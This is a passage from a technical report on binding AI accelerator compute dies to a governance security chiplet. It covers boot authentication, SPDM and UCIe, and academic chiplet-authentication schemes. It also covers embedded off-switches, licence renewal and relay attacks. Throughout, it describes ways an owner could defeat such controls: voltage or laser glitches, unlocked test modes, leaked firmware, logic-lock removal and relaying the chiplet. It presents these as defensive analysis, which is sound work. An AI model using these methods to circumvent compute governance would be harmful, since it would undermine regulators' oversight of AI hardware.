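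Signing the Diffie-Hellman values X and Y ties the session key K to the two dies' identities. Otherwise an attacker on the wire could let the genuine signatures through, substitute other Diffie-Hellman values, and end up sharing a key with each die. The session key matters because the rest of the exchange proves only that the right chiplet was present for a few milliseconds. An owner could leave the chiplet connected for that long, then cut the wire and send the compute die false instructions for the next month. If every later message carries a tag made with K and a running count, the owner can't forge, repeat or reorder the messages.

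No field shows where the chiplet is, so genuine answers relayed from another building also pass. A later section covers the other methods needed to detect relayed answers.

### Before any firmware runs

A compute die has to run this exchange when it can trust very little. The host computer belongs to the owner, and the firmware usually sits in a flash memory outside the package, where the owner can rewrite it. The die can rely only on what left the factory with it: its circuits, its fuses and its boot ROM, a short program that the mask prints into the silicon. A reasonable order of events is this:

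1. A fixed circuit, with no software, reads the die's lifecycle state and pairing record from the fuses. It keeps the arithmetic circuits in reset.
2. A small control processor starts the boot ROM, using only memory on the die itself.
3. The ROM tests the random number generator and opens a slow, simple link to the chiplet.
4. The two dies run the four-message exchange.
5. If it succeeds, the ROM loads the compute die's firmware, verifies the maker's signature on it, and passes it the session key.
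6. The firmware brings up the fast links and the arithmetic circuits.

The compute die waits for the chiplet at step 4, so the chiplet must not also wait for the compute die, or neither would start. The chiplet needs to boot by itself from its own ROM and verify its own firmware first. It can make the compute die wait at a later stage without conflict. In the Rambus design described by Semiconductor Engineering, the main security chiplet lets the platform enter its privileged states only after the required chiplets have booted approved firmware that hasn't been rolled back to an older version. A governance chiplet could apply the same rule after step 6, before it grants a licence.

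A maker should probably put a minimal exchange in ROM, where nobody can remove it, and follow it with a fuller one in firmware, after step 5, where later updates can correct mistakes. If the exchange were only in firmware, the owner could avoid it with one properly signed firmware image that skips it, such as an early release or a diagnostic build for the factory. A single leaked image would work on every accelerator of that design, which makes it a class break.

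### SPDM, the industry protocol

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) defines an exchange very like this one, so accelerator makers would not have to invent their own. DMTF is a standards body whose members include AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and SPDM lets the parts of a computer authenticate each other over many kinds of connection. Version 1.4, from May 2025, supports post-quantum algorithms. The edition adopted by ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, is based on the older version 1.3.1, according to DMTF (2026), so a maker that cites only the ISO number may be specifying a protocol without post-quantum algorithms.

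SPDM calls the side that starts the exchange the Requester and the other side the Responder. The compute die should be the Requester, because a session that uses public keys always authenticates the Responder, while authenticating the Requester is optional. Message 1 corresponds to the KEY_EXCHANGE request, which carries 32 random bytes and a Diffie-Hellman value. Message 2 corresponds to the response, which carries the chiplet's own random bytes and Diffie-Hellman value, plus a signature. Messages 3 and 4 correspond to FINISH and its response. SPDM signatures also cover a different fixed phrase in each direction, which serves the same purpose as the "chiplet" and "compute" labels.

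The two sides first exchange six more messages to agree on a version, capabilities and algorithms. The later signatures also cover these messages, so an attacker who altered them to force a weaker algorithm would be detected. If only one algorithm is acceptable in a package, the boot ROM should refuse any other.

In SPDM, unlike in the exchange above, the chiplet's signature covers the chiplet's public key but not the compute die's. Only the compute die's signature, in FINISH, covers both. A compute die that started its arithmetic circuits as soon as it had verified the chiplet's signature would therefore be open to the identity substitution described earlier, so it should wait for the response to FINISH before starting them.

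SPDM lets a vendor give each component the other's public key in a trusted environment, such as a factory, so that the two don't need to send certificates. The full mutual exchange then needs no extra messages. However, this mode assumes that a die already holds the whole key, and the pairing record contains only a hash. The partner would have to send its key first by some other route, such as a vendor-defined SPDM message.

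SPDM leaves most of what binding needs up to the manufacturer. Only four of its requests are mandatory: the three that open the connection and one that retries when the other side wasn't ready. Key exchange and mutual authentication are optional, so a chiplet could conform to SPDM without signing anything. DMTF recommends a new Diffie-Hellman value for each session but doesn't require it. The specification mentions environments where two particular endpoints can communicate only with each other, as two paired dies do, but puts the security of such environments outside its scope.

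SPDM has a shorter exchange for dies that use a shared secret instead of public keys. The secret should be at least 128 bits long, and DMTF recommends 256. The Responder's nonce is optional, to accommodate very simple devices. If the chiplet omits it, an attacker can replay an old session to the chiplet and make it appear that its compute die is present. The compute die is still safe from replay because it always contributes a fresh value. DMTF also warns that a signature from one exchange doesn't prove who is on the other end of a shared-secret session opened afterwards, so a die that checks a signature and then opens such a session might be talking to two different parties.

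Full SPDM is also a lot to implement in a boot ROM, where any bug is permanent. It has dozens of message types, three certificate formats and rules for splitting long messages into chunks. A fixed subset with one protocol version and one set of algorithms would be better. The firmware could run the complete protocol later, including a second connection with the roles reversed so that the chiplet can query which firmware the compute die is running.

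### The management channel between dies

The messages also need a path. Version 2.0 of Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard for connections between dies in a package, added a management layer alongside the data traffic. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery*, this layer keeps working whatever state the data traffic is in. It therefore suits a boot exchange, which has to happen before the fast links carry anything.

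One component in the package acts as the management director, which discovers and configures the other dies and serves as what the UCIe Consortium calls the "manageability root of trust". A security chiplet would suit this role. A slide in the Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) lists SPDM in each chiplet's management software, alongside secure boot and firmware authentication.

Version 3.0, from August 2025, standardised a way to download firmware over the management channel early in start-up and extended the reach of the slower side channel to 100 millimetres, according to the announcement on Business Wire. The longer reach would help a chiplet at the edge of a large package communicate with every compute die. If early download lets the compute die receive firmware before it has authenticated the sender, the boot ROM has to store that firmware without running it until step 5.

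However, the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) lists the management layer as an optional feature, and DQIndia's *UCIe Consortium intros 3.0 spec with 64 GT/s performance and enhanced manageability* reports that it is also optional in version 3.0, so that companies can implement only what they need. Two dies can therefore both conform to UCIe and have no management channel in common. Being the director also gives the chiplet authority only over dies that accept a director. A compute die that can start without a director isn't bound to the chiplet, so the maker has to design the die not to start without one.

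The management layer can also extend outside the package, through a bridge to the server's ordinary management wiring. Data centre operators want this for monitoring, but it gives an attacker another way to attack the binding. The compute die's ROM should therefore not accept the security chiplet's messages through the bridge.

### SAFE-SiP, AuthenTree and iTrustlet

Researchers have designed several schemes specifically for authenticating chiplets, but nearly all of them address a different problem. They protect the integrator, a company that buys dies from several vendors, has them assembled in a plant it doesn't control, and wants to know whether it received what it ordered.

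*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) addresses a further concern, that vendors may not want the integrator to learn the secret identifiers in their chiplets. Each chiplet scrambles its identifier with random bits, using a technique called a garbled circuit, and hashes the result. A trusted chiplet belonging to the integrator compares the hash with a value from the vendor. If they match, the trusted chiplet stores the hash in one-time-programmable memory. It repeats the comparison at every later boot and disables any chiplet that fails.

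The team synthesised the design for a 14-nanometre process, using software to translate it into logic gates and estimate their size and power, but did not make a chip. Adding the design to five open processors and accelerators increased their area by between 1.15% and 7.92% and their power by between about 2% and 34%, with the largest increases for the smallest processor. Authentication took 96 to 192 clock cycles. At the fastest clock that the reported 8.5-nanosecond signal path allows, 192 cycles take about 1.6 microseconds.

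It is unclear how the scheme prevents replay. Tashdid and colleagues attribute the protection to random bits that make each output unique, but a later boot compares the new hash with a stored one, and the two can match only if the output repeats. An attacker who recorded a repeating output could replay it. The exchange as they describe it has no fresh challenge from the verifying chiplet, which is the usual defense against replay.

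Their second scheme removes the garbled circuit and adds a nonce. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) also object to trusting a single verifying chiplet, since an attacker who compromised it would control every decision. In *AuthenTree*, several integrator chiplets first check each other, then jointly check the rest, and a chiplet passes only if enough integrators agree. If a check fails, a different group repeats it over different wires to find out whether the chiplet or the wiring is at fault.

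AuthenTree occupies about 7,000 square micrometres when synthesised for the same 14-nanometre library, an overhead of 0.48% to 2.02% on the five designs. On an accelerator with an 850-square-millimetre compute die, the overhead would be less than a thousandth of 1%. The hash takes 96 cycles at 1 gigahertz, so authentication takes less than a microsecond, though this covers only hashing and no public-key signature. The speed is of little advantage to an accelerator that starts a few times a month, which can easily spare the 1 to 10 milliseconds that Tashdid and colleagues give for a rival scheme with post-quantum cryptography.

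*Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to binding. It describes the iTrustlet, a block that combines authenticated encryption with a physical unclonable function. This function is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random manufacturing variations, which give each die a fingerprint. Together with a conventional root of trust, the iTrustlet is meant to ensure that the chiplets in a package are "unaltered and unreplaced". It also protects updates to a hardware firewall that limits what chiplets can do in the field.

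| Scheme | Test platform | Area overhead | Power overhead | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-SiP | 14 nm synthesis | 1.15–7.92% | 2.11–34.08% | The chiplet is the one its vendor described |
| AuthenTree | 14 nm synthesis, FPGA tools | 0.48–2.02% | 0.13–1.83% | Several integrator chiplets agree that the chiplet is genuine |
| iTrustlet | FPGA and ASIC (custom chip) implementations | 1.24% and 0.49% | 1.84% and 1.2% | The root of trust still has its original chiplets |

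SAFE-SiP's stated purpose is to prove provenance to an integrator. Its stored hashes tie the verifying chiplet to particular partners, but the partners store nothing about the verifier, so nothing in a compute die removed from the package would stop it from running elsewhere. AuthenTree is deliberately further from a lifelong bond, because it lets customers add, replace and remove chiplets without reauthorising the whole system. An owner who swapped the security chiplet would be using an intended feature. AuthenTree's central aim of making no single chiplet indispensable also conflicts with a governance scheme's need for an indispensable security chiplet.

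iTrustlet's goal of detecting replacement is half of a binding. The guarantee is that the root of trust will notice a missing or changed chiplet. A governance scheme needs the compute die to notice a missing or changed root of trust, because that is the part the owner wants to remove. The hardware in all three schemes could probably support this with little change. What they lack is a record on the compute die's side and a refusal to run without the partner it names.

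### A signature algorithm fixed in silicon

The boot ROM has to contain the code or circuit that verifies the chiplet's signature. Changing it means making new masks and new dies, and every die already sold keeps the old version. A maker could leave a way to patch the ROM, but that would also give the owner a way to replace the code that enforces the pairing. The signature algorithm therefore has to stay secure for as long as anyone would want to run the accelerator without its chiplet. For a die designed in 2027, that could easily be into the mid-2030s.

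SPDM 1.4 supports the main candidates, and DMTF gives their signature sizes.

| Algorithm | Signature size in bytes | What its security depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-256, P-384) | 64, 96 | Elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break |
| ML-DSA (44, 65, 87) | 2,420, 3,309, 4,627 | Problems on structured lattices, which are regular grids in many dimensions |
| SLH-DSA, small variants | 7,856 to 29,792 | The hash function only |
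| SLH-DSA, fast variants | 17,088 to 49,856 | The hash function only |

Signature size matters less here than on the internet, because even the longest signature in the table would cross a modest link of 100 megabits a second in about four milliseconds, once per boot. The main burden is the hardware needed for the computation. In the AuthenTree comparison, an FPGA version of a rival scheme needed 1,842 logic blocks for post-quantum key agreement alone, and 76,999 once it included Dilithium, the algorithm that became ML-DSA. A compute die that only verifies signatures would need much less, and could do the work in software on its control processor. Signing, which the chiplet must do, is harder, and with SLH-DSA it is slow on a small processor unless the chiplet has a circuit for hashing.

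Securing key agreement is less urgent than securing signatures. An eavesdropper who records a session today and breaks its Diffie-Hellman exchange in 2035 gets the key to a session that ended years earlier. To take over a running accelerator, an attacker would have to break the exchange while the session was still open. But a forged signature would let the owner start the accelerator at any time.

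The choice between the post-quantum signatures depends partly on how confident a maker is that structured lattice problems will stay hard to solve. ML-DSA's security depends on these problems, and researchers could find a fast algorithm for them, perhaps a quantum one, during the accelerator's working life.

That possibility doesn't rule out ML-DSA for software, since an update can replace the algorithm if it proves weak. A boot ROM can't be updated, so its maker has to judge whether the algorithm will still be secure in ten years. The risk doesn't justify going back to elliptic curves, but it weakens the case for making ML-DSA the only permanent check.

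Requiring two signatures of different kinds can protect against a flaw in one of them. Pairing ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature is popular because it guards against an unexpected flaw in ML-DSA that an ordinary computer could exploit. It would not help against a quantum attack on lattices, because a machine that could run one could probably break the elliptic curve too. SLH-DSA is a better partner because it is built on a hash function instead of lattices, and the ROM already has a hash function. SPDM 1.4 permits only one signature algorithm per connection, so the two dies would have to run the protocol twice and derive their working key from both results.

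A simpler second check is a secret key S shared by the two dies and different in every package, in line with Petrie's suggestion of adding shared-key checks to protect against quantum computers. The session key becomes K = HMAC(S ∥ Z, T), and the rest of the exchange stays the same. An attacker would then need both to forge the chiplet's signature and to extract S from one of the dies, and would have to repeat the extraction for each package. The addition requires 32 bytes of protected memory in each die and very little new code.

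## Compute dies that will not run unpaired

The handshake at boot checks whether the compute die's own chiplet is present, and the die must then act on the result. In the simplest designs, a single check switches the die on, so an attacker only has to defeat that check. In stronger designs, the die cannot do useful work unless the chiplet keeps supplying something it needs.

### Gating on a single result

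Gating means keeping the compute die inactive until a check passes. The die can hold its arithmetic circuits in reset, which fixes their storage elements at their starting values so no program can run. It can also withhold the clock, the regular pulse that moves data from one step to the next, or disconnect the circuits from the power supply. With any of these methods, the circuits should be inactive by default.

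The handshake's weakness is that it ends in a yes or a no. An attacker who can turn the no into a yes doesn't need the chiplet's key. A voltage glitch or a laser pulse can do this by causing an error just as the die makes the comparison. Most attempts fail, but an owner can restart the accelerator as often as they like. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded and each took ten seconds, the owner would need about 28 hours on average. The accelerator would then run without its chiplet until the next restart.

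A common defence, which Petrie and Aarne mention, is to repeat the important steps and look for inconsistencies. If the attacker had to fool two checks separately, the average attack time in this example would rise from 28 hours to about 32 years. In practice, one disturbance of a shared power supply can upset both checks, so the gain is smaller. Petrie also suggests varying the timing of the checks, which makes the right moment harder to hit, and adding circuits that detect glitches. These measures make the attack harder, but whether the die runs still depends on one answer.

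An attacker would not need the fault if the die's test mode were unguarded. Factory test functions can shift values into a die's storage elements, so anyone who unlocked these functions could write a pass into the register that holds the result. If the same token unlocked every die of the design, this would be a class break. The maker therefore has to keep the gate's registers out of reach of the test functions, and the die should clear any earlier pass whenever it enters or leaves test mode.

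The fab can still test an unpaired die with its memory and external links switched off. The die generates test patterns internally, runs them through its arithmetic circuits, and outputs only a short checksum of the results.

### Firmware that only the chiplet can decrypt

Another approach is functional dependence, in which the compute die cannot work without something the chiplet supplies. In a simple form, the maker could encrypt the compute die's firmware and store the decryption key in the chiplet, which would decrypt the firmware at each start and send it to the compute die. An attacker who skipped the identity check would still have a die with no firmware to run.

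Every unit runs the same firmware, so an attacker would need to get a decrypted copy only once to unlock all their devices. Petrie and Aarne raise this objection to a related design, in which breaking into a tamper-sensing enclosure destroys the key. A rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the decrypted firmware, or someone might read it out of one working accelerator. Secure boot would not reject the copy, because it would carry the manufacturer's genuine signature.

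Encrypting the firmware with a different key for each package doesn't help, since every copy decrypts to the same program. Petrie and Aarne also consider withholding tuned coefficients, which are settings the accelerator needs to work properly. If the maker measured them separately for each die, a stolen set would suit only one die. But anyone who obtained the maker's measurement procedure could tune every die. The scheme would be secure only if the procedure needed factory equipment that an owner couldn't buy or imitate.

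The dependence also ends once the firmware has loaded. An owner who could disconnect the chiplet without stopping the accelerator could use the accelerator without restriction until the next restart. In a stronger design, the compute dies would also need the chiplet while running workloads.

### An interlock on the data path

Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a governance component on the main data path. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the interlock, so it can monitor or block them. An accelerator cut off from its interlock might keep processing what was already in its memory, but it could not receive new work or return results.

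The compute die has to encrypt everything it sends and decrypt everything it receives, using the session key from the handshake, because the chiplet's position alone doesn't bind the two dies. An owner could remove the chiplet and join the wires on either side, or fit a plain relay in its place. With encryption, a substitute that lacks the key can send only data that decrypts to noise. The die must also have no diagnostic setting that lets its links accept unencrypted data, since an attacker could use it to bypass the encryption.

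Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an Nvidia H100 using AES-GCM, a standard method that both encrypts data and authenticates it. AES with a 256-bit key has 14 rounds of about four operations per byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit integers, so

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

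| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, to the rest of the server | 128 | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to other accelerators | 900 | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11% |

Their printed calculation for PCIe uses the memory bandwidth by mistake, but 128 gigabytes a second gives the 0.5% they report.

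These percentages are order-of-magnitude figures and serve only as a rough guide to the extra silicon and power. The H100 reaches its top speed only on matrix multiplication, which is of little use for AES, so a real design would have dedicated encryption circuits. The chiplet also needs matching circuits at its end of each link, and a second set if the traffic is to stay encrypted on its way to another accelerator.

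An interlock has to cover every way into the package. If it covered only PCIe, a neighbouring accelerator could still send in work over NVLink. The two links together carry 1,028 gigabytes a second, which brings the overhead to about 3.9%. Most designs would probably not route memory traffic through the chiplet, because that traffic stays inside the package and routing it would add much more overhead and delay every access. Network cards already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second as data passes through them, which is close to the speed of the PCIe link, but NVLink would need nine times that rate.

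If an interlock can't keep up with the data, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating only a random sample of it. Every block would carry a tag, but only some tags would be real, and an attacker couldn't tell which. Authenticating one block in ten would reduce the NVLink overhead to about 0.3%. However, the data would travel unencrypted, so if an attacker disabled the check, the compute die could use the data without the chiplet's help.

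*2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) simulates a similar design for ordinary processors. It puts the security circuits in an active interposer, which contains logic as well as wiring. The design's 64 processor cores sit on chiplets that can communicate with the rest of the system only through this interposer. The paper rejects a separate security chiplet partly because it would become a bottleneck for that traffic. An accelerator's interlock would be less of a bottleneck if it handled only traffic leaving the package and let the compute dies exchange data directly.

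Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in a review also titled *2.5D Root of Trust*, give another reason to check messages on the path between the dies. A security chiplet elsewhere receives only the information that the network between the dies delivers to it. They report an average performance loss of about 4% when the interposer checks messages in a 64-core system. Programs that often needed data from outside their own core's cache lost more, and the figure may not apply to accelerators because AI workloads move a lot of data.

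Neither design, as it stands, would bind an accelerator's compute dies to its security chiplet. Both are meant to contain malicious chiplets, and Nabeel and colleagues exclude physical attacks by the user. The processor chiplets are unmodified commercial parts, so they would presumably also work on an ordinary interposer without a guard. Encryption tied to the pairing record would have to make the compute dies depend on the security chiplet.

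### Thousands of locks inside the compute die

All the designs described so far concentrate the defence in one or a few places. Petrie's embedded off-switches spread it across the compute die, in thousands of small security blocks that each control a little of the die's essential logic. One block might contain a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of the data's address. If enough of these switches stop working, the accelerator's results are useless.

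Each block keeps its own usage allowance, which follows four rules:

1. It starts at zero when the power comes on.
2. It rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence.
3. It falls by one with each operation that the block allows.
4. When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

To get a licence, the block generates a 128-bit random nonce, which the accelerator sends, usually through its owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. Nobody has to trust the route, because the block rejects any licence that was altered or was signed for an earlier nonce. If a million accelerators had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences in total, and the chance that a new nonce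 matched any earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵.

Each block is small, with 40,000 transistors. Most of them are in the signature checker, which needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors per gate. Ten thousand blocks use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this budget "appears tight" once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use. Side-channel protection matters less here because a block that checks signatures with a public key has no secret to leak. Glitch detection would still take space, but even if the blocks were four times as large, they would occupy only 2% of the transistors.

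Putting a separate check in each block resists fault attacks better than gating because one induced fault unlocks only one block. An attacker would have to disrupt thousands of separate circuits, or physically alter them without damaging the working logic beside them. Randomly varying the timing of the checks prevents a single glitch from hitting them all at the same stage.

But the blocks may share a weakness. If factory test functions could write to the allowance counters, an attacker could fill all 10,000 at once. A mistake in the block's design would appear in every copy. A programmer might also find a way to compute using only circuits that no block controls, so Petrie wants auditors to confirm that several blocks guard every path. If each block guarded only its own arithmetic unit, an attacker who opened half of the blocks could use half the accelerator, so some blocks should control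 paths that all the units share.

Petrie would mix several kinds of block so that one flaw doesn't unlock them all. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence must supply the 50 bits that a nonce selects. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper could know half the stored bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the 25 or so unknown bits in a licence, at one attempt a second, would take about a year. That seems optimistic if each failed guess brings a new nonce, because some nonces will select mostly bits the attacker already knows. The attacker would then need (4/3)⁵⁰ attempts on average, or about 20 days for each block.

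### Locks that attackers cut out

Research on logic locking gives some evidence of how such designs fail. Logic locking adds gates to a chip's design so that the chip works correctly only with a secret key, which is meant to stop a dishonest fab from selling working copies. In a simple version, a gate on a wire reverses the signal unless it receives the right key bit. Mark Tehranipoor's proposal for locked dies uses a form of logic locking. According to Edwards, a security module loaded into a reprogrammable chip at boot could hold the code that fully activates the package.

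Many attacks on logic locking try to work out the key, but a removal attack gets rid of the lock. The attacker starts with the locked circuit and looks for one that needs no key and gives the same output as the original for every input. Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*, found that several locks built to withstand key-guessing were vulnerable because the protective circuit was separate from the circuit it protected, so an attacker could identify it and cut it out. Azar, Kamali and colleagues (2019), in *Threats on Logic Locking*, describe how designers then tried to make the protective circuit harder to find, but attackers still found it from the unusual statistics of its signals.

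Stronger cryptography doesn't stop a circuit from computing correctly if the lock scrambles only its outputs. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (Tambe, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lock that scrambles outputs with a stream of bits that changes every clock cycle. On the two larger test circuits, the scrambled outputs were wrong in 199 of 200 trials for one and all 200 for the other. But the wires just before the scrambler carried the right answer every time, even when the lock had the wrong key.

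Tambe and colleagues then moved the scrambling to points inside the circuit. Reading each scrambled wire separately gave wrong results in 99 of 100 trials on the largest circuit, because errors at one point spread to the next. An attacker who knew the positions and corrected the scrambling at each one in order still recovered the circuit perfectly. Without knowing the positions, the attacker would face about 10⁴⁵ possible combinations, but they acknowledge that anyone could find the positions by rerunning the method used to choose them.

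*Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes a removal attack on a design locked with a block cipher. The attacker finds the cipher's outputs, cuts the cipher away, and works out what values it was supplying to the rest of the circuit. Those values are constants, so the attacker can hardwire them in place of the cipher.

The same test applies to a compute die. A pass signal is a constant, so an attacker can replace even the most elaborate handshake with a permanent "yes". Decrypted firmware is also a constant, though a much longer one. An interlock is harder to replace because it supplies new data throughout the work. Each embedded off-switch also ends in an "enabled" signal that an attacker could fix in place, so that design relies on the number of blocks and the difficulty of altering each one.

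Removing the lock is much harder for an accelerator's owner than in these experiments. The researchers worked on a file describing the circuit. Software can make 10,000 changes to such a file in moments, and a fab can then make any number of dies without the lock. The owner has finished dies and must physically alter each one. A state that could manufacture advanced dies from an edited file could avoid the lock, but it would have little need for the locked accelerators.

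Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, blame many of the failures on adding locks to a finished design "as an afterthought". They represent the circuit's gates as bits, encrypt the bits, and turn the result back into a different circuit, with a second circuit to correct its outputs. In their tests, they assume that the attacker has no working chip to compare with the design. An accelerator's owner has plenty of working chips, so the results don't show that this approach would protect a compute die.

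### What a chiplet adds to the off-switches

Petrie's blocks take licences directly from the authoriser, without needing a security chiplet, and the owner's ordinary computers can carry the messages. If the only rule is that an owner must have a current licence, this may be the better design, since there is no separate chiplet to remove. But it moves the governance function back inside the maker's proprietary die, which is harder for outsiders to inspect.

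A chiplet becomes useful when permission depends on what the accelerator has been doing. The blocks count operations but can't determine whether those operations belong to a permitted job. A chiplet on the data path could record that activity and issue licences to the blocks itself.

The blocks would then have to recognise one particular chiplet. They could all read its public key from the pairing record, but an attacker who changed the signal on that shared route could give every block a false key. The factory could avoid this by adapting Petrie's version with shared secret keys. At pairing, it would write a different 256-bit key into each block and give the chiplet one secret from which to calculate them all. For 10,000 blocks, the compute die would need 2.56 million antifuses, but an attacker who extracted the chiplet's secret could unlock only that package. Other blocks could keep checking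 the authoriser's signature, so neither the chiplet nor the authoriser could start the accelerator alone.

### How often the chiplet must renew permission

Periodic renewal limits how long a compute die can run after it loses its chiplet. The compute die sends the chiplet a new nonce at intervals, and each correct reply gives the die a fresh allowance. If the largest allowance lasts T at full speed, removing the chiplet after boot gives the owner at most T of further use from each accelerator.

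Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that an owner who loses contact with the authoriser has time to restore it, if necessary by physically carrying storage devices. But an owner planning to break the rules could remove every chiplet just after a renewal and keep computing until the licence expired. On a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, the number Meta used to train Llama 3, a one-week licence would allow 112,000 accelerator-days of computation. That is nearly enough to match the training run for DeepSeek's V3 model, which used 2,048 accelerators for 56 days, or about 115,000 accelerator-days.

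A chiplet in the same package doesn't need a network to renew the allowance, so it could do so every ten seconds. Removing all 16,000 chiplets would then give the owner about 44 accelerator-hours. The chiplet itself could hold a week-long licence from the authoriser, so a network failure would not stop the work. This combination of short allowances and tolerance for network failures is probably the best reason to keep a chiplet alongside the off-switches.

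The limit works only if the allowance has a maximum. Under Petrie's second rule, each licence adds to the existing allowance, so an owner might otherwise collect a year's worth before removing the chiplet. Resetting the allowance to zero at power-on stops the owner from using it after a restart. Because the allowance is counted in operations instead of hours, the die doesn't need a trustworthy clock, but an idle die keeps its allowance for as long as it has power.

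Renewal also helps against induced faults. A fault that got past one check would keep the dies running for only ten more seconds, so the attacker would have to induce one 8,640 times a day unless they found a way to freeze the counter. Renewal does not help if the genuine chiplet is still responding from another building, or if it grants permission because someone is feeding it false measurements.

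### Latency, design effort and false refusals

Encryption need not slow the links much. In AES-GCM, the circuit can calculate the scrambling bits before the data arrives, then combine them with the data almost instantly. The authentication tag comes after the data, so the compute die must either wait for it or start work on data that it may have to discard. The two dies must also keep strict count of their messages, because using the same AES-GCM nonce twice can expose the secret key. Off-switches add some delay to the circuits they control, but designers can put them on paths with timing slack.

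Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. They think 20% might be acceptable with strong political support. If an interlock's share of computing power is a fair measure of its cost, an interlock covering PCIe and NVLink, with a 3.9% share, would be acceptable under regulation but too expensive as a voluntary measure.

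The design work may be a bigger obstacle than the silicon. Placing thousands of security blocks complicates the layout of a die, and only the accelerator's maker can do it. An interlock depends less on the accelerator's internal design, but its designers may have to upgrade it as the links get faster. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that off-switches and guarantee processors were plausible but had no working prototypes, and that it was an open question how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor would reduce performance. Off-switches also send data out of the building. The nonces from 10,000 blocks total 160 kilobytes, and the owner of an isolated data centre may worry about what else the messages could contain.

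Owners will also care how often the system stops a legitimate job. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about nine a day. With a renewal every ten seconds, a cluster of that size would make 138 million renewals a day. If one in a million failed by chance and each failure stopped an accelerator, that would add 138 interruptions a day. Letting the allowance cover three renewal periods would almost eliminate these, because three attempts in a row would have to fail. The compute dies could then run for up to 30 seconds after an owner removed the chiplet, instead of ten.

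Permanent failures are harder to tolerate. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a year, about 1% of accelerators with 10,000 blocks would have a block break each year, or 160 in a cluster of 16,000. The design can't let a broken block leave its logic switched on, because attackers would then try to break blocks on purpose.

For lapsed licences, at least, an accelerator could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an accelerator without a current licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Its owner could still diagnose a fault or request a new licence, but a hundred unlicensed accelerators would do only as much work as one licensed accelerator.

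## Relaying or deceiving the genuine chiplet

The boot exchange proves that the compute die's partner has the right key, but not that the partner is still in the same package. If an owner detaches the paired chiplet and reconnects it to the compute dies over a longer path, every check still passes.

The owner could use a relay like this to deceive a regulator who relies on the chiplet to show where the accelerator is. A chiplet on a laboratory bench also no longer receives the signals it received in the package, so the owner can choose what it measures.

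### The cuckoo problem

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) described this problem for the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in many ordinary computers. A TPM signs a record of the software that its computer has loaded, and a user can check the record with a trusted device. However, the maker's certificate shows only that the signing key belongs to some genuine TPM. Malware can therefore mount what Parno called a cuckoo attack, forwarding the user's challenge to a TPM in the attacker's own machine and returning that TPM's genuine attestation of clean software.

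Parno wrote the user's reasoning in formal logic to find the faulty step, which was

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In words, if computer c reports that it contains TPM t, then it does contain t. With this rule, the logic proves that an infected computer is both trusted and untrusted. Parno proposes replacing the computer's report with better evidence. This could be a hardwired connection that reaches only the local TPM, or a trusted person's statement of which TPM is inside, such as a hash of its public key printed on the case.

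A pairing record works like the printed hash, with the factory as the trusted party. It excludes every chiplet except one, but it only describes the package as it was at assembly. Parno could assume somebody trustworthy was guarding the computer, so its TPM would stay in place. A governance scheme can't assume this, because the owner has both dies and may want to separate them.

Parno also explained why two simpler remedies fail. Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't help if the attacker has physically extracted a TPM's key and given it to the malware. Timing the reply would not have worked either, because TPMs took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably. An average TPM took long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. A security chiplet can answer much faster, but an imitation holding its extracted key could sit beside the compute die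 and also reply on time.

### Attestations borrowed from another machine

Confidential computing uses protected areas of a processor to keep a customer's data from the machine's operator. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the researchers' 2025 physical attack, which used less than $1,000 of equipment. They report that they could present another computer's genuine Nvidia GPU attestation as their own because nothing tied the attestation to one machine.

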